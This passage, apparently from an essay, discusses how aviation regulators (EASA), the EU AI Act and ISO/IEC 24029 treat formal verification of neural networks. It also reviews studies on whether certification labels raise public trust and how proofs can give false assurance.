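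The paper comes closest to requiring proof for the step where engineers convert a trained network for use on an aircraft. EASA expects that they will need specific verification methods to show that the conversion has not damaged the network's properties, but it lists formal methods only as an example ("e.g. formal methods"). EASA also expects manufacturers to repeat the stability and robustness checks if they want to use an approved network at a different airport or on different hardware.

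In a paper for a September conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) lists what the agency has issued since then. In November 2025, it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. In June 2026, it released a draft of Concept Paper Issue 03, which EASA (2026) says adds other AI techniques and systems that operate with little or no human involvement. The conference paper includes robustness testing among the evidence an authority should expect, but does not mention formal proof.

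Much of this framework is still unfinished. AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026, but EASA's September paper does not mention one. The industry's own standard for machine learning on aircraft is also still in development, according to Kirov's 2026 talk *Assurance of Machine Learning in Aviation*.

*Bounding the Black Box* (2026) argues for statistical certification instead, saying that formal verification is intractable for networks with more than a few thousand neurons. That is too pessimistic, since the runway classifier has 8,000 neurons and verifiers have proved some properties of much larger networks. It is harder to answer the paper's other objection, that a manufacturer buying a network from a supplier may not get the weights a verifier needs.

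Regulators can approve an unsafe system even when it contains no neural network. American regulators certified the Boeing 737 MAX in 2017, after delegating much of the work to Boeing employees. A flight-control program pushed the plane's nose down in response to faulty sensor readings, contributing to two crashes that killed 346 people. The program mostly did what its designers had specified. A proof that it met its specification would not have shown that the specification was dangerous, or that Boeing was wrong to assume pilots would quickly correct the problem.

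### The AI Act and ISO/IEC 24029

The European Union's 2024 AI Act sets requirements for AI systems it classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring. Articles 13 and 15 deal with concerns similar to opacity and sensitivity to noise.

Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires a provider to make a high-risk system transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output and use that output properly. The instructions must describe the system's purpose and limitations, and the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity against which the provider has tested and validated it. They must also include, where applicable, information that helps to explain the output. A provider could probably meet these requirements with a well-documented black box, because the article does not require anyone to trace how the parameters produced an answer.

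Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life. The system must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, for example through backup systems. The article also requires measures against attacks, including adversarial examples. It does not set a value of ε or a minimum certified accuracy.

These requirements do not apply yet. Most were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, published in July 2026, amended the Act and postponed them. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI built into certain regulated products.

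Neither date applies directly to aircraft. The Act leaves aviation to its own safety law but requires lawmakers to take Articles 13 and 15 into account when they write aviation rules on AI. EASA drafted its November 2025 proposal in response to that part of the Act. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, an online commentary, explains that the amendment moves machinery to a similar arrangement.

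ISO/IEC 24029 is a series of international documents about the robustness of neural networks. Part 1, a technical report from 2021, gives an overview of statistical, formal and empirical methods. In part 2, ISO/IEC (2023) set out how to use formal methods. It covers four kinds of property:

- Stability: whether the output stays the same across a range of inputs.
- Sensitivity: how much the output varies as the inputs change.
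- Relevance: how much each input affects the output.
- Reachability: whether a system that acts repeatedly in its surroundings can reach a given state.

Part 2 gives engineers a common method for proving properties of a network, but the standard is voluntary. None of these documents makes a formal proof a general condition for approving a neural network. A manufacturer can offer a proof as evidence, but tests can satisfy most of the same requirements under both the AI Act and EASA's guidance.

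Under the AI Act, a provider puts the CE mark on a high-risk system to declare that it meets the rules. For most stand-alone systems, the provider does the assessment itself. Someone who sees the mark cannot tell whether it rests on a proof or a set of tests, and may wrongly assume that an independent authority examined the system.

### Whether approval changes trust

People say that approval would reassure them. In a 2023 survey of 17 countries by the University of Queensland and KPMG, 75% said they would be more willing to trust AI systems if there were assurance mechanisms such as monitoring for accuracy or an independent ethics review. But the respondents were predicting their own reactions, so the survey is weaker evidence than an experiment.

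Nicolas Scharowski and colleagues studied labels more directly in *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (2023). They interviewed 12 people and surveyed a census-representative sample of 302 about AI in low-stakes and high-stakes situations. Labels significantly increased trust and willingness to use AI in both, and the effect was stronger when the stakes were high. The interviews suggested that labels could ease worries about privacy and data protection, but that worries about a model's performance were harder to address. A proof of robustness concerns performance, so a label may convey it less easily than it conveys a promise about data.

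Later results were less encouraging. *In Seal We Trust?* (2024), a preregistered online experiment by Magdalena Wischnewski and colleagues, found that seals for AI systems generally had no effect on trust, although trust rose among people who trusted the institution that issued the seal. Participants most wanted seals to cover verification, but they understood seals about verification least well.

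*Do citizens trust trustworthy AI?* (2023), by Bjorn Kleizen and colleagues, comes closest to testing the value of a robustness guarantee. In two online experiments, the researchers told people about six kinds of ethical safeguard in government AI projects, including technical robustness, legal compliance and human oversight. This information had little or no effect on people's trust or their support for the projects. Their existing trust in government, trust in AI and concerns about privacy were much better predictors of both.

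A visible label on a product may persuade people more than a description of safeguards in a government project, which would explain some of the disagreement. The subjects also differed, and all three studies measured what people said about systems they had not used. The results suggest that approval can help, but mainly when people already trust whoever gives it. This fits the view, discussed earlier, that much distrust of AI is distrust of institutions. If so, a proof would do little for people who distrust the regulator that accepts it.

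None of these experiments appears to have told participants that a system had a mathematical proof. A suitable test would tell one group nothing about a classifier, show a second group its test results, tell a third that it had a proof, and tell a fourth about both the proof and the proof's limits. Researchers could then measure how often each group followed the classifier when it was right and when it was wrong. Without such a test, the claim that formal verification builds public trust is a guess.

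Agence Europe's *EASA identifies several concerns among aviation professionals regarding introduction of AI* reports that about two-thirds of the aviation professionals who responded to an EASA survey had reservations about AI. They cited risks including the limits of AI's performance, data protection, liability and security. Most aviation AI has not yet been through a complete approval process, so the survey cannot show whether approval would change respondents' minds.

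### The risk of false assurance

If approval raises trust, it may raise it too much. A company could truthfully advertise the runway classifier as "mathematically proven to withstand changes in brightness" for the images where the verifier succeeded. A reader might conclude that the classifier reliably recognises people on a runway, although it mislabels about one test image in seven.

Companies can also choose what to prove. If a company fails to prove that its model is robust for a useful value of ε, it can try a smaller value, or prove robustness to changes in brightness and leave out noise. The proof would be valid, but the company would have chosen what to prove based on what it wanted to claim on the label.

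Benjamin Edelman's *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2009) found that websites with a privacy seal from TRUSTe, a leading provider at the time, were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one. Dishonest sites had more to gain from looking trustworthy, and TRUSTe's requirements were too weak to keep them out. A mathematical proof is harder to obtain than such a seal, but a specification that is easy to meet could have a similar effect.

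A label for proven robustness could lead buyers to choose worse products, because networks trained so that their robustness can be proven usually make more mistakes on ordinary images.

Supporters of formal verification can reply that every system has limits, and that a proof at least requires someone to write them down. An unverified classifier may be just as vulnerable to noise, but its buyer has no precise statement of those limits to examine. The specifications for ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system described earlier, define exactly which situations they cover, so a careful reader can see that none of them guarantees that the system will prevent a collision, and can ask the manufacturer what other evidence there is.

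This is a good reply for engineers, regulators and large buyers, who can read a specification and have the power to ask for more. It is much weaker for passengers and patients, who see at most a mark or a short phrase. Adding the limits to the label might help, but only if people read and understood them, and the experiments on seals give little reason to expect that.

Regulators can protect those people by writing the limits into the approval, so that they don't need to know what anyone has proved about a network. Under an approach like Cofer's, an authority could allow a vision network to help ground staff find defects during maintenance, but refuse to let it land an aircraft.
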